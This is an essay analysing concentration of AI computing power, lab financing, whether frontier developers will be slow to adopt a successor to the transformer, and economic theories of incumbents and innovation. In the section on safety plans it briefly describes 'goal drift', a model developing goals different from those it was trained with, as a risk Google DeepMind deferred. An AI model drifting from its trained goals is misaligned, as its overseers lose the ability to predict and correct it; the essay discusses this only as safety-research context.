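If the five laboratories were the whole market, their shares would be 28.5, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 per cent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be

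28.5² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

The U.S. Department of Justice would classify the five laboratories' score of 2,220 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated. But five equal laboratories would score 2,000, so nearly all of the 2,220 comes from the decision to count only five. The score is best read as an upper bound, because Epoch AI's list so far covers only American developers and leaves out everyone who uses AI chips for other purposes.

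The five laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100e. The world had about 20 million in chips sold, but some of those were still in warehouses or waiting for installation. If installation takes a quarter of a year, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and the laboratories used 38 per cent of them. Their contribution to a worldwide index would then be 0.38² × 2,220, or about 320. Similar calculations for the other links give a rough picture of the whole chain:

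| Link | Largest holders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 |
| Most advanced fabrication | TSMC | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 3,300 |
| Chip design, by computing power sold | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | about 4,700 |
| Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | at least 1,150 |
| Use | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | a few hundred, or 2,220 for the five laboratories alone |

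The memory figure is the score for three companies with equal shares. The ownership figure assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split their combined share equally, which gives the lowest possible result.

Concentration in the chip supply chain is highest at the start and lowest among the users, so breaking up the leading laboratories would leave most of it in place. Even a hundred developers would still depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and, mostly, Nvidia's designs.

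### What the rest of the world's chips do

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is the best evidence against the idea that a few laboratories control the means of doing AI research. The conclusion depends somewhat on how long chips take to install. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, probably bringing the share back below half.

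Much of the remaining computing power runs systems that few people would call frontier AI. Meta used roughly 0.8 million H100e for its recommendation systems and other core business, more than SpaceXAI had in total. Google has similar needs in advertising and search. Other chips run systems for generating images and sound, or for biology and robotics. Smaller language-model developers and companies that run open-weight models for customers also use some.

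China's developers are among these smaller users. Chinese companies together own about a million H100e, less than Anthropic alone was using. They can also rent chips abroad, and some have obtained smuggled ones. This computing power has been enough for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek to come within months of the American leaders, and Moonshot did so with a hybrid model.

Not all the computing power outside the five laboratories is available for new research. Chips used to select advertisements earn money, and their owners would want a good reason to give them up. Most also belong to the hyperscalers that run or supply the leading laboratories. When Meta wanted to catch up in frontier AI in 2025, it could reassign chips within the company, whereas an independent group with a promising architecture has to persuade someone to rent chips to it.

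### Whether the leaders will take the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a simple calculation. Suppose the two companies use 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

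20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80. If the two companies split an 80 per cent share equally, they alone would contribute 3,200 to the index for users, compared with 200 at the start.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AI computing capacity has probably increased since December 2025. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending is growing about four times a year. Total AI chip sales are growing about 2.5 times a year. Rental prices rose this year, so the spending figures overstate the growth in the two companies' capacity, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

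SpaceXAI shows how quickly the ranking can change. The two Colossus data centres owned by its parent company, SpaceX, grew to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. But SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which left SpaceXAI with perhaps 1.1 million.

There are good reasons to expect growth to slow before the end of the five-year calculation, which is not a forecast. Two companies that already use most of the world's chips can't keep growing faster than the total supply. Quadrupling every year from then on would require the industry to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The hyperscalers are also already near a financial limit. In June 2026, their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash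 flow by the third quarter.

### How suppliers ration scarce capacity

Chips are in short supply. Hyperscalers were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but even that would not buy enough computing power to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

Price only partly determines who gets supply. Suppliers also want customers who will make early, long-term commitments, because a factory or data centre takes years to pay for itself. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them.

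Cloud contracts commonly run for about five years, and the largest customers reserve capacity before it is built. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes an agreement for Anthropic to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, nearly twice the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Smaller cloud companies can also rely on a few buyers. CoreWeave, the largest specialist in renting out AI chips, got 65 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from two customers. Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI.

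Suppliers also support their customers financially. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a newer arrangement, in which a supplier guarantees a customer's debts.

A company set up to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPUs is borrowing up to $34.5 billion from investors. It is buying the machines in stages and leasing them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Five projects also borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, and Google similarly promised to cover part of the loss if the company renting them falls behind on its payments.

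The interest rates show roughly what such support is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part of the TPU debt, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the part without a guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference would come to $660 million a year. Some of that is because the guaranteed lenders are repaid first, so the guarantee itself is worth less than $660 million a year.

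Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its infrastructure plans, and Epoch AI concludes that lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading laboratories soon. That conclusion does not apply to a start-up with an untested architecture. Broadcom gains from guaranteeing Anthropic's debt because Anthropic will fill a gigawatt of data centres with TPUs. It has no such incentive to guarantee the debt of a company that needs a few thousand chips for an experiment. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to support more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. They name OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers.

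This way of allocating chips favours large, established buyers, and would even if there were many of them. It doesn't obviously favour the transformer. A lender who relies on five years of lease payments cares whether the customer will still have revenue, and OpenAI or Anthropic could change architecture on the same chips without breaking a lease. But it makes large amounts of computing power harder for newcomers to get, so if new architectures come mainly from newcomers, the field may take longer to test them.

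### Whether newcomers can rent

Developers can rent computing power, and the Colossus deals give an idea of the price. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 of SpaceX's chips. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, has a deal for $150 million a month.

If Google's chips are Nvidia Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e and cost about $4.50 per H100e per hour. In August 2025, long contracts went for $1.30 to $1.60. The comparison is rough because the deals may include other services, but a buyer in a hurry seems to pay about three times as much as one who signed a long contract a year earlier.

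At Google's price, Reflection AI's $150 million a month would rent about 45,000 H100e. With the same assumptions about efficiency as before, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take all of them about a year, which is too long to be practical. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than three months, and only two developers are known to have trained a model with more compute than that. A well-funded start-up can therefore rent enough computing power to test an architecture at close to frontier scale, but it would cost about $1.8 billion a year and the supplier would be a company that trains competing models.

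Early experiments are far cheaper. Renting eight H100s for as long as the larger 2017 transformer took to train would cost about $3,000, even at $4.50 an hour per GPU.

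## The argument that the leaders will be slow, and what rests on it

Anyone can rent the chips for an early experiment for a few thousand dollars, so the price of a first trial can't explain why the leading developers still build on one method. The fullest case for expecting them to stay with it comes from one of those developers, Google DeepMind. In April 2025 its researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan depends on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main source of progress for the foreseeable future, and the researchers give their reasons for assuming this.

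### Google DeepMind's case

The assumption could fail if progress within the current paradigm stalled before AI became dangerous, or if another paradigm replaced the current one. The researchers argue against a stall on the grounds that computation, data and better algorithms have driven progress for decades, that all three can plausibly keep growing at past rates until 2030, and that this growth will keep producing progress. They cite an estimate that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be technically feasible by 2030.

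Their first argument against displacement is a first-mover advantage in capital and skills. The compute of the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and the cost of training frontier systems had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Developers commit years in advance to data centres intended for the current paradigm, which a new one could not use as efficiently. Workers' skills are specialised too. Coursera, an online education company, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023, and the researchers expect this growing workforce to contribute mostly to the methods it knows.

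They also expect investors to neglect alternatives while the current paradigm keeps improving. An unproven approach is riskier and takes longer to pay off. A switch could also leave developers with data centres and expertise worth much less than they cost.

Finally, the researchers know of no competitor, mature or immature, that comes close in performance or speed of progress. They admit that this isn't decisive, because science has been through many paradigm shifts and nobody can keep track of every project. The absence of a rival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if investors put little money into alternatives, few will mature, even if some would have been better.

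The paper includes the counterargument that if frontier models need exponentially more computation, they also need exponentially more capital, which makes a paradigm that delivers the same capability for less money more attractive. The researchers still expect the current paradigm to receive the vast majority of investment, but the counterargument has grown stronger since they wrote. A method that cut Anthropic's computing bill by 20 per cent would now save it nearly $2 billion a quarter, while a developer a hundredth of the size would save less than $20 million from it. Large developers therefore have more to gain from cheaper methods. This is a stronger reason to invest in designs that do the same work at lower cost, such as hybrid models, than in long-term research on something entirely different.

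### A definition wide enough to include the next transformer

DeepMind's definition of the paradigm is broad enough to include a frontier model without attention. It apparently also covers the introduction of the transformer in 2017. The researchers present the rise of transformers as part of the trend they expect to continue, noting that in computer vision these models beat the older convolutional networks only when trained on far more than a million images. By this definition, the leading architectures for both text and images have already been replaced without a change of paradigm.

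A prediction that broad is fairly safe, but we can infer little from it about how quickly the leaders would adopt the next transformer. The reasons behind it are also weaker when the change is smaller. A return to hand-written expert systems would leave most of the world's AI chips unused. A move to state-space layers would require new software and might favour somewhat different chips, but developers could keep their buildings, power supply, training data and most of their staff. The transformer also has a close competitor among architectures. Moonshot's hybrid Kimi K3 was within months of the frontier in 2026, although it keeps some full attention.

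### Many investors in one method

None of DeepMind's claims depends on there being few firms. In fact, DeepMind supports the first-mover advantage by pointing out that a wide range of developers has invested in the current paradigm. Skills belong to people who can change employer, and an untested idea is no less likely to fail if fifty companies could try it instead of five. If ten times as many owners shared the same data centres, each would have a tenth as much to lose from stranded assets, but also a tenth as much business to protect or expand.

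The number of firms could still matter for reasons that the paper doesn't discuss. A monopolist's new product takes customers from its old one, whereas a firm with rivals can take customers from them. Economists have modelled this difference formally. More developers would also make more separate decisions about what to try, and one success might be enough to persuade the others to follow. But DeepMind's argument on its own supports only the claim that heavy investment slows a change of method, not the claim that concentration does.

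### The same pattern as a complaint

Several well-known researchers see the same convergence and think it is a mistake. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that it came from the appeal of a predictable return. Once developers had a recipe for pre-training, they knew that more data and computation would give a better model. Open-ended research offers no such assurance. According to Sutskever, scaling crowded out everything else from about 2020, until there were more companies than ideas. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and he thinks they generalise far worse than people. If he is right, adding more companies would not obviously help.

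Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, blames competition. In *How Competition Is Stifling AI Breakthroughs*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in October 2025, he argued that record amounts of money and talent had narrowed research. He said that investors want returns and that researchers doing standard work have to assume three or four other groups are doing the same thing, so they hurry and choose safe projects. This reminded him of the years before 2017, when researchers published many small variations on recurrent networks that came to seem rather pointless once the transformer appeared.

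Jones's account of the transformer's origin counts against blaming concentration for slow paradigm change. He says the idea came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard scribbles at Google, with no pressure from management. Google was very large and profitable, and it gave its researchers time that they used well. Jones regrets the loss of that freedom, but a company with secure profits can probably give it to researchers more easily than one of fifty start-ups short of cash.

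Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he told the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026 that laboratories hire one another's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating, and the result is a monoculture. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg had backed his research at Meta, but that in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory to connect the research division with the team behind the Llama models, and the division got drawn into short-term goals. LeCun has a rival company to promote, so his account is hardly neutral. If it is accurate, though, Meta gave up some of its exploration while trying to catch up with stronger competitors, which looks more like pressure from rivals than the complacency of a dominant firm.

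LeCun explains his technical objection in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive. A language model can give a probability to every word that might come next, because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun wants systems that learn a simplified representation of a scene and predict only within that, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following individual molecules. With such a "world model", a machine could predict the likely results of an action before taking it and search for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

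This would be a big change from today's chatbots, but it would still use learning and search. As long as it also benefited from scale, it would fall within the current paradigm as DeepMind defines it. So LeCun's prediction that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence doesn't contradict DeepMind's prediction.

In the same conversation, LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers to show that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network. He concludes that people quickly adopt a technology that brings a real benefit. The example also suggests a simpler explanation for the neglect of world models, which is that they have not yet shown such a clear benefit.

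A paper that LeCun wrote with three others puts more of the blame on tools. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that shared software and benchmarks create momentum behind one architecture and narrow the search for others. The field can then get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change will improve even though a very different one would be better. They think models that write one token after another are such a design, because their errors accumulate. LeCun has expressed this as a formula. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

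P = (1 − e)^n

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, the formula gives it a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a mistake, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. But the formula is a poor guide to how well reasoning models handle long problems, because it treats errors as independent and doesn't account for the model recovering from them, which these models often do by noticing a wrong step and going back.

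### The reply that the method still works

The leaders may simply be staying with an approach that works. On the fixed set of tests that Sebastian Raschka used to compare open and closed models, the best closed score rose by as much as 9 per cent in the three months to early December 2026. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

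The critics concede much of this. In remarks published by the Japanese financial group MUFG, Jones said that he had not turned against the transformer and that it was still producing major advances, for example in coding agents. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, accepted that language models do well at programming and mathematics. He attributes this to the predictable sequences in those fields and now bases his case on the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

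Progress alone can't show that the leaders chose well, since another method might have progressed faster. Recurrent networks were still improving when the transformer arrived. Jones suspects that transformers are so good that people have stopped looking for anything better. If so, one would still expect test scores to rise steadily.

The progress does weaken the inference that developers who keep using a method must be locked into it. A developer that stood to lose nothing on its data centres would also keep using a method that was improving this fast. To show that the leaders are slow, a critic would need to point to an alternative that had already done better at the work frontier models do, and that the leaders had ignored. None of these critics has done so. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about how machines could learn more as people do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss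 them.

The recent gains are also better evidence for DeepMind's broad paradigm than for the transformer, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed a good part of their architectures without outsiders knowing.

### What a shift would do to safety plans

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that if they are wrong and progress stalls, much of their work loses its relevance, but so do the dangers it was meant to prevent. If a new paradigm takes over instead, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider their whole approach.

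DeepMind's planned measures against misuse rely on concentration as well as on a familiar method. DeepMind would secure a dangerous model's weights against theft, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor or restrict who uses it. These measures all assume that dangerous capabilities appear in frontier models that a central developer controls. If those capabilities came instead from a combination of parts that anyone could reproduce, an attacker could build the same system without the safeguards.

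A successor to the transformer could fit the researchers' definition of the current paradigm and still bring forward a risk that they had deferred. That risk is "goal drift", in which a model would develop new concepts while reasoning and end up with different goals from those it had after training. The researchers deferred it partly because, according to the paper, the parallel processing that makes transformers efficient to train also limits their ability to reason through many steps that each depend on the last. They suspect that reasoning powerful enough for goal drift may need a significantly different architecture.

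### A new paradigm from a small group

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need hardly any of the leaders' resources. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a much more efficient learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The algorithm's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people with essentially the same brains as their distant ancestors to invent farming, science and computers.

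Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a system with human-level abilities from scratch. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then do it. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take little work, perhaps 30 person-years at most. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. In Byrnes's scenario, the leaders' huge investments neither prevent the change nor help them much when it comes. Invention, proof at scale and adoption would happen almost together, because no expensive test would be needed.

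He bases his estimate of the computation on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. His examples of simple ideas that came late include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The alternatives developers have built so far give him little support, since hybrid models save computation on long texts but far less than a factor of a thousand overall.

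Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize but which he thought might still have an elegant proof. AI has since helped to prove it, which strengthens an objection he had dismissed, that language models will find the next paradigm themselves. If so, the laboratories that can run the most copies of the best models would have a large advantage, and a small group would be less likely to make the discovery.

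### Developers the law could miss

Several laws regulate AI developers according to their size, measured by training compute or revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves its strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million.

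A developer of the kind Byrnes imagines would fall far below these limits. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 1/4,000 of the European threshold and 1/40,000 of the Californian one. A single H100 running at 35 per cent of its peak speed would complete the training in about twelve weeks, for roughly $9,000 at $4.50 an hour. Byrnes thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the large data centres are and what runs on them.

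Much smaller savings would be enough to escape the thresholds. A method five times as efficient would bring a run the size of Grok 4's down to California's limit, and one fifty times as efficient would bring it down to Europe's. Ordinary improvements have already saved more than that. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computation. The laws can therefore miss a capable model without any change of paradigm. A new paradigm could reduce the computation needed much further, and its developer might be one that regulators had never heard of.

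Revenue thresholds can miss well-funded developers too. By November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion but was focused on research and had no settled plan for making money. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before it had much revenue, it would avoid California's strictest duties but still be subject to others.

The laws leave some room for correction. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or number of users justify it, but only after someone has noticed the model.

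## What economic theory predicts about leaders and new technology

A company that replaces its own successful method gives up what the old one would have earned, while a newcomer has no such earnings to lose. Economists have studied this difference since the 1960s, and their models give the clearest reasons for thinking that the number of leading firms, as well as the size of their investments, affects how soon an industry changes method. But the models differ on the direction of the effect, and a small change in assumptions can reverse it.

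### The replacement effect

Suppose an incumbent earns 10 from the established method and would earn 15 from a better one. It would gain 5 by switching. A newcomer that introduced the better method and drove the incumbent out of the market would gain all 15. If the better method costs 8 to develop, only the newcomer has a reason to develop it.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared how much a cheaper way of making a product is worth to a monopolist that no other firm can challenge and to an inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains P′ − P. The inventor can earn all of P′ if the invention is drastic, meaning firms using the old method can't compete even when the inventor charges the full monopoly price. Economists now call the monopolist's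 weaker incentive the replacement effect.

The replacement effect is proportionally strongest for small improvements. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 58, the monopolist's profit rises by 41, while an inventor in a competitive industry can charge a royalty of 2 on 40 units and earn 80. If the invention cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the inventor 2,025. The monopolist's incentive is about half of the inventor's in the first case and four-fifths in the second. Arrow proved that this pattern holds generally. The replacement effect is therefore a better explanation for a leader's reluctance to make modest improvements than for its reluctance to make revolutionary ones.

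Arrow also defined monopoly narrowly, counting a temporary monopoly that new firms can challenge with their own innovations as closer to competition. He expected even competitive industries to invest too little in research, especially basic research, because it is risky and other firms get much of the benefit. Some neglect of distant alternatives would therefore be normal in a field with any number of firms.

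His proof doesn't cover all new products, because a monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new versions to different customers and earn more than a newcomer could with the new one alone. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, found that this can give the monopolist the stronger incentive to innovate when the products suit different tastes, but not when the new one is simply better. A model that beats its predecessor at everything is simply better, while one that handles long documents cheaply but is worse at finding single details might suit different tastes.

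### Pre-emption

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reversed Arrow's result by changing one assumption. In their model, a newcomer could compete with the monopolist for a patent on the new method, and the firm that spent more on research won it.

If the incumbent wins, it earns 15. If the newcomer wins, the two compete, and the incumbent earns 6 and the newcomer 7. The incumbent will therefore spend up to 9 to win the patent, and the newcomer at most 7. The incumbent's present profit of 10 no longer affects the decision, because it will disappear whichever firm wins. In general, the incumbent outbids the newcomer if

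profit of a single seller > incumbent's profit after entry + newcomer's profit after entry

In this example, a single seller's profit of 15 exceeds the combined profit of two competing sellers, 6 + 7. This condition usually holds because competition lowers prices and therefore total profit. It fails for a drastic invention, because a newcomer who won would drive out the incumbent and also earn the full 15.

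Gilbert (2006), in a survey of the debate titled *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, lists what the result requires. The biggest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must keep out everyone else, there must be no other way into the market, and the newcomer must be unable to sell its patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell patents, newcomers that are better at research always win the race. In the example, a newcomer that won could sell the patent to the incumbent for any price between 7 and 9, and both would be better off.

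The result also assumes a single incumbent. Gilbert cites work by John Vickers showing that when many equal incumbents compete and the improvement is small, a newcomer will outbid any one of them. The Cournot formula used earlier for the number of firms in a market shows why. Each of N equal firms earns S/N², where S is customers' total spending. Let S be 3,600 and suppose the improvement is so small that its main effect is to let one more firm in:

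| Incumbents | Each earns now | Each earns after entry | Most an incumbent would pay | Most the newcomer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 225 | 175 | 225 |
| 5 | 144 | 100 | 44 | 100 |

With three or more incumbents, no single firm has enough reason to shut a newcomer out, since most of the benefit would go to the others. A monopolist or one of two dominant firms has more reason to pre-empt entry.

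### When the date of success is uncertain

More spending on research makes a discovery likelier but doesn't guarantee it. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that with this uncertainty the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time. In her model, a firm's chance of making the discovery by time t is

1 − e^(−ht)

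where h is its success rate, which rises with its spending. According to Gilbert, her result holds for drastic inventions and some others. If the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent may still invest more than twice as much as the newcomer.

The earlier numbers, now taken as yearly profits, show how the replacement effect and pre-emption combine. Suppose both firms have the same success rate h and spend the same on research, and let k be h divided by the interest rate. If we leave out research costs, the benefit of a slightly higher success rate is proportional to

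incumbent: 5 + 9k
newcomer: 7 + 7k

The 5 is the incumbent's gain in Arrow's argument, and the 9 is what it stands to lose to a rival. When neither firm is likely to succeed soon, k is small and the newcomer tries harder. The incumbent tries harder once k is above 1, which at an interest rate of 10 per cent means a success rate above 10 per cent a year.

For a drastic invention, the winner earns 15 and the loser nothing:

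incumbent: 5 + 15k
newcomer: 15 + 15k

The newcomer's incentive always exceeds the incumbent's by 10, which is the incumbent's present profit. But this difference matters less as success becomes more likely. At a success rate of 50 per cent a year, the incumbent's incentive is 80 and the newcomer's is 90. A leader that thinks a rival is close to a breakthrough should pursue it almost as hard as the rival does.

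The effect of accumulated experience differs across the models that Gilbert surveys. In some, a firm with a lead can ensure that it wins, so its rivals give up. In others, the leader relies on the knowledge it already has and cuts its spending, which gives followers a chance to catch up. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether leaders will be slow unless we know how research in the industry works.

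### Leaders that misjudge the change

All these models assume the leader understands the new technology and picks the most profitable response. Management researchers have looked for reasons a leader might fail to do so.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's 1990 paper on architectural innovation is about changes in how a product's parts fit together. "Architecture" here applies to any product, not just neural networks. A company that makes ceiling fans, for example, understands motors and blades but may struggle to design a portable fan, because it has organised its teams, and the problems they look for, around the old arrangement of the parts. It could fail to see what has changed even if it had every financial reason to adopt the new design.

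Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) puts less weight on engineering. Christensen started with the hard disk industry because its generations were so short, the same reason geneticists study fruit flies. He argued that leading companies failed because they listened to their best customers, who had no use for a smaller drive that stored less. The first buyers of these drives were in new markets that large companies saw as too small and unprofitable. By the time the smaller drives were good enough for the main market, newcomers had a lead in making them.

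The replacement effect is strongest when the new product takes many sales from the old one. Christensen argues that leading firms hesitate even when the two products share almost no customers, and Henderson and Clark argue that leading firms may fail even when their customers are asking for the new product.

In AI, Christensen's pattern best fits the early use of alternatives to full attention on phones and other small devices, a market that matters less to the leading developers than programming or office work. It fits Moonshot's Kimi K3 poorly. That hybrid model competes directly for the leaders' customers, and Christensen found that established companies were usually good at improvements their existing customers wanted.

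Newcomers can also affect how quickly the leader responds. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in *Management Science*, models an entrant that chooses when to launch a new technology and an incumbent that decides whether and when to switch to it. The entrant can delay or prevent the incumbent's response by launching at the right moment, which may be early or late. A start-up with a promising architecture may therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it, and a slow response by the leaders would not always mean they were complacent.

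### The test on hard disks

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami used the same industry to measure how much of the leaders' delay came from incentives. Igami found that fear of losing sales of existing products explained at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers, even though incumbents had strong motives to pre-empt rivals and lower costs.

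An earlier version by Igami (2013) describes the method in detail. He compiled yearly records of the world's 178 disk-drive makers over 23 years. Across all changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the next generation of drives, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers.

He then concentrated on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. From sales and prices he estimated how readily buyers replaced one kind with the other and how much profit each company made. He used these profits to work out what entry and adoption must have cost for the companies' actual decisions to make sense. Finally, he simulated the industry again with one influence removed at a time. The gap in the results is the difference between the percentages of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period:

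| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All influences present | 10.32 |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.27 |
| Companies ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and newcomers face the same cost of adoption | 51.73 |

In the second simulation, Igami split each incumbent into one company that sold old drives and another that was free to launch new ones. This roughly halved the gap, and in the published version lost sales account for slightly more of it. Pre-emption, by contrast, made incumbents adopt sooner. In the model, an incumbent's yearly chance of adopting reached 37 per cent just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1 per cent once about a dozen companies were making the new drives. By then, too little profit was left for another producer, though no patent kept latecomers out.

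Much of what looked like organisational failure may thus have been a reasonable response to incentives. But the incumbents Igami studied weren't necessarily better at innovation. He estimated their cost of adoption at 1.99, against 4.60 for newcomers, but newcomers could recover 4.00 by selling up if they left. He suggests that most of the newcomers' cost was for entering the industry, and that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

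The study doesn't link the delay to concentration. Igami describes the industry as fairly competitive, yet its incumbents were still slow. Their slowness didn't hold the industry back for long, either. At the peak, ten newcomers were making only the new drives, alongside seven incumbents that made both kinds. How much slow leaders delay a field depends largely on whether newcomers can enter, which is much harder at the AI frontier than it was in disk drives.

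His study also covers only adoption. The companies shared a technical roadmap and knew that smaller drives were coming. AI developers have no such agreement about what will follow the transformer.

### Does having more rivals speed up innovation?

The best-known study of a single pair of rivals, *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011), found that competition slightly slowed progress. Goettler and Gordon fitted a model of the market for personal-computer processors, where Intel and AMD had about 95 per cent of sales, to data from 1993 to 2004. They measured innovation by how many quality steps the industry's best processor gained per quarter. In the model, this rate was 0.599 with both companies in the market and 0.624, or 4.2 per cent higher, without AMD. When they replaced AMD with an exact copy of Intel, the rate fell to 0.501, because fierce price competition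 reduced the return on research.

Intel would have innovated faster as a monopolist because processors last for years. Replacements made up 82 per cent of personal-computer purchases in 2004, so even without rivals, Intel would have had to keep improving its chips to persuade people to upgrade. But prices would have been 50 per cent higher, and customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year.

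AI services lack this feature because most customers pay by the month or by use, so a monopolist that stopped improving its model would go on collecting fees. Goettler and Gordon also found that two firms innovate more than one when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when enough new customers keep arriving. Both conditions fit AI fairly well. Easy copying, however, makes competition less favourable to innovation. In a variant with two equal firms, innovation was 11.2 per cent above the monopoly level when the laggard's benefit from the leader's work was set at 40 per cent of their estimate for processors, but it fell below the monopoly level at the full estimate.

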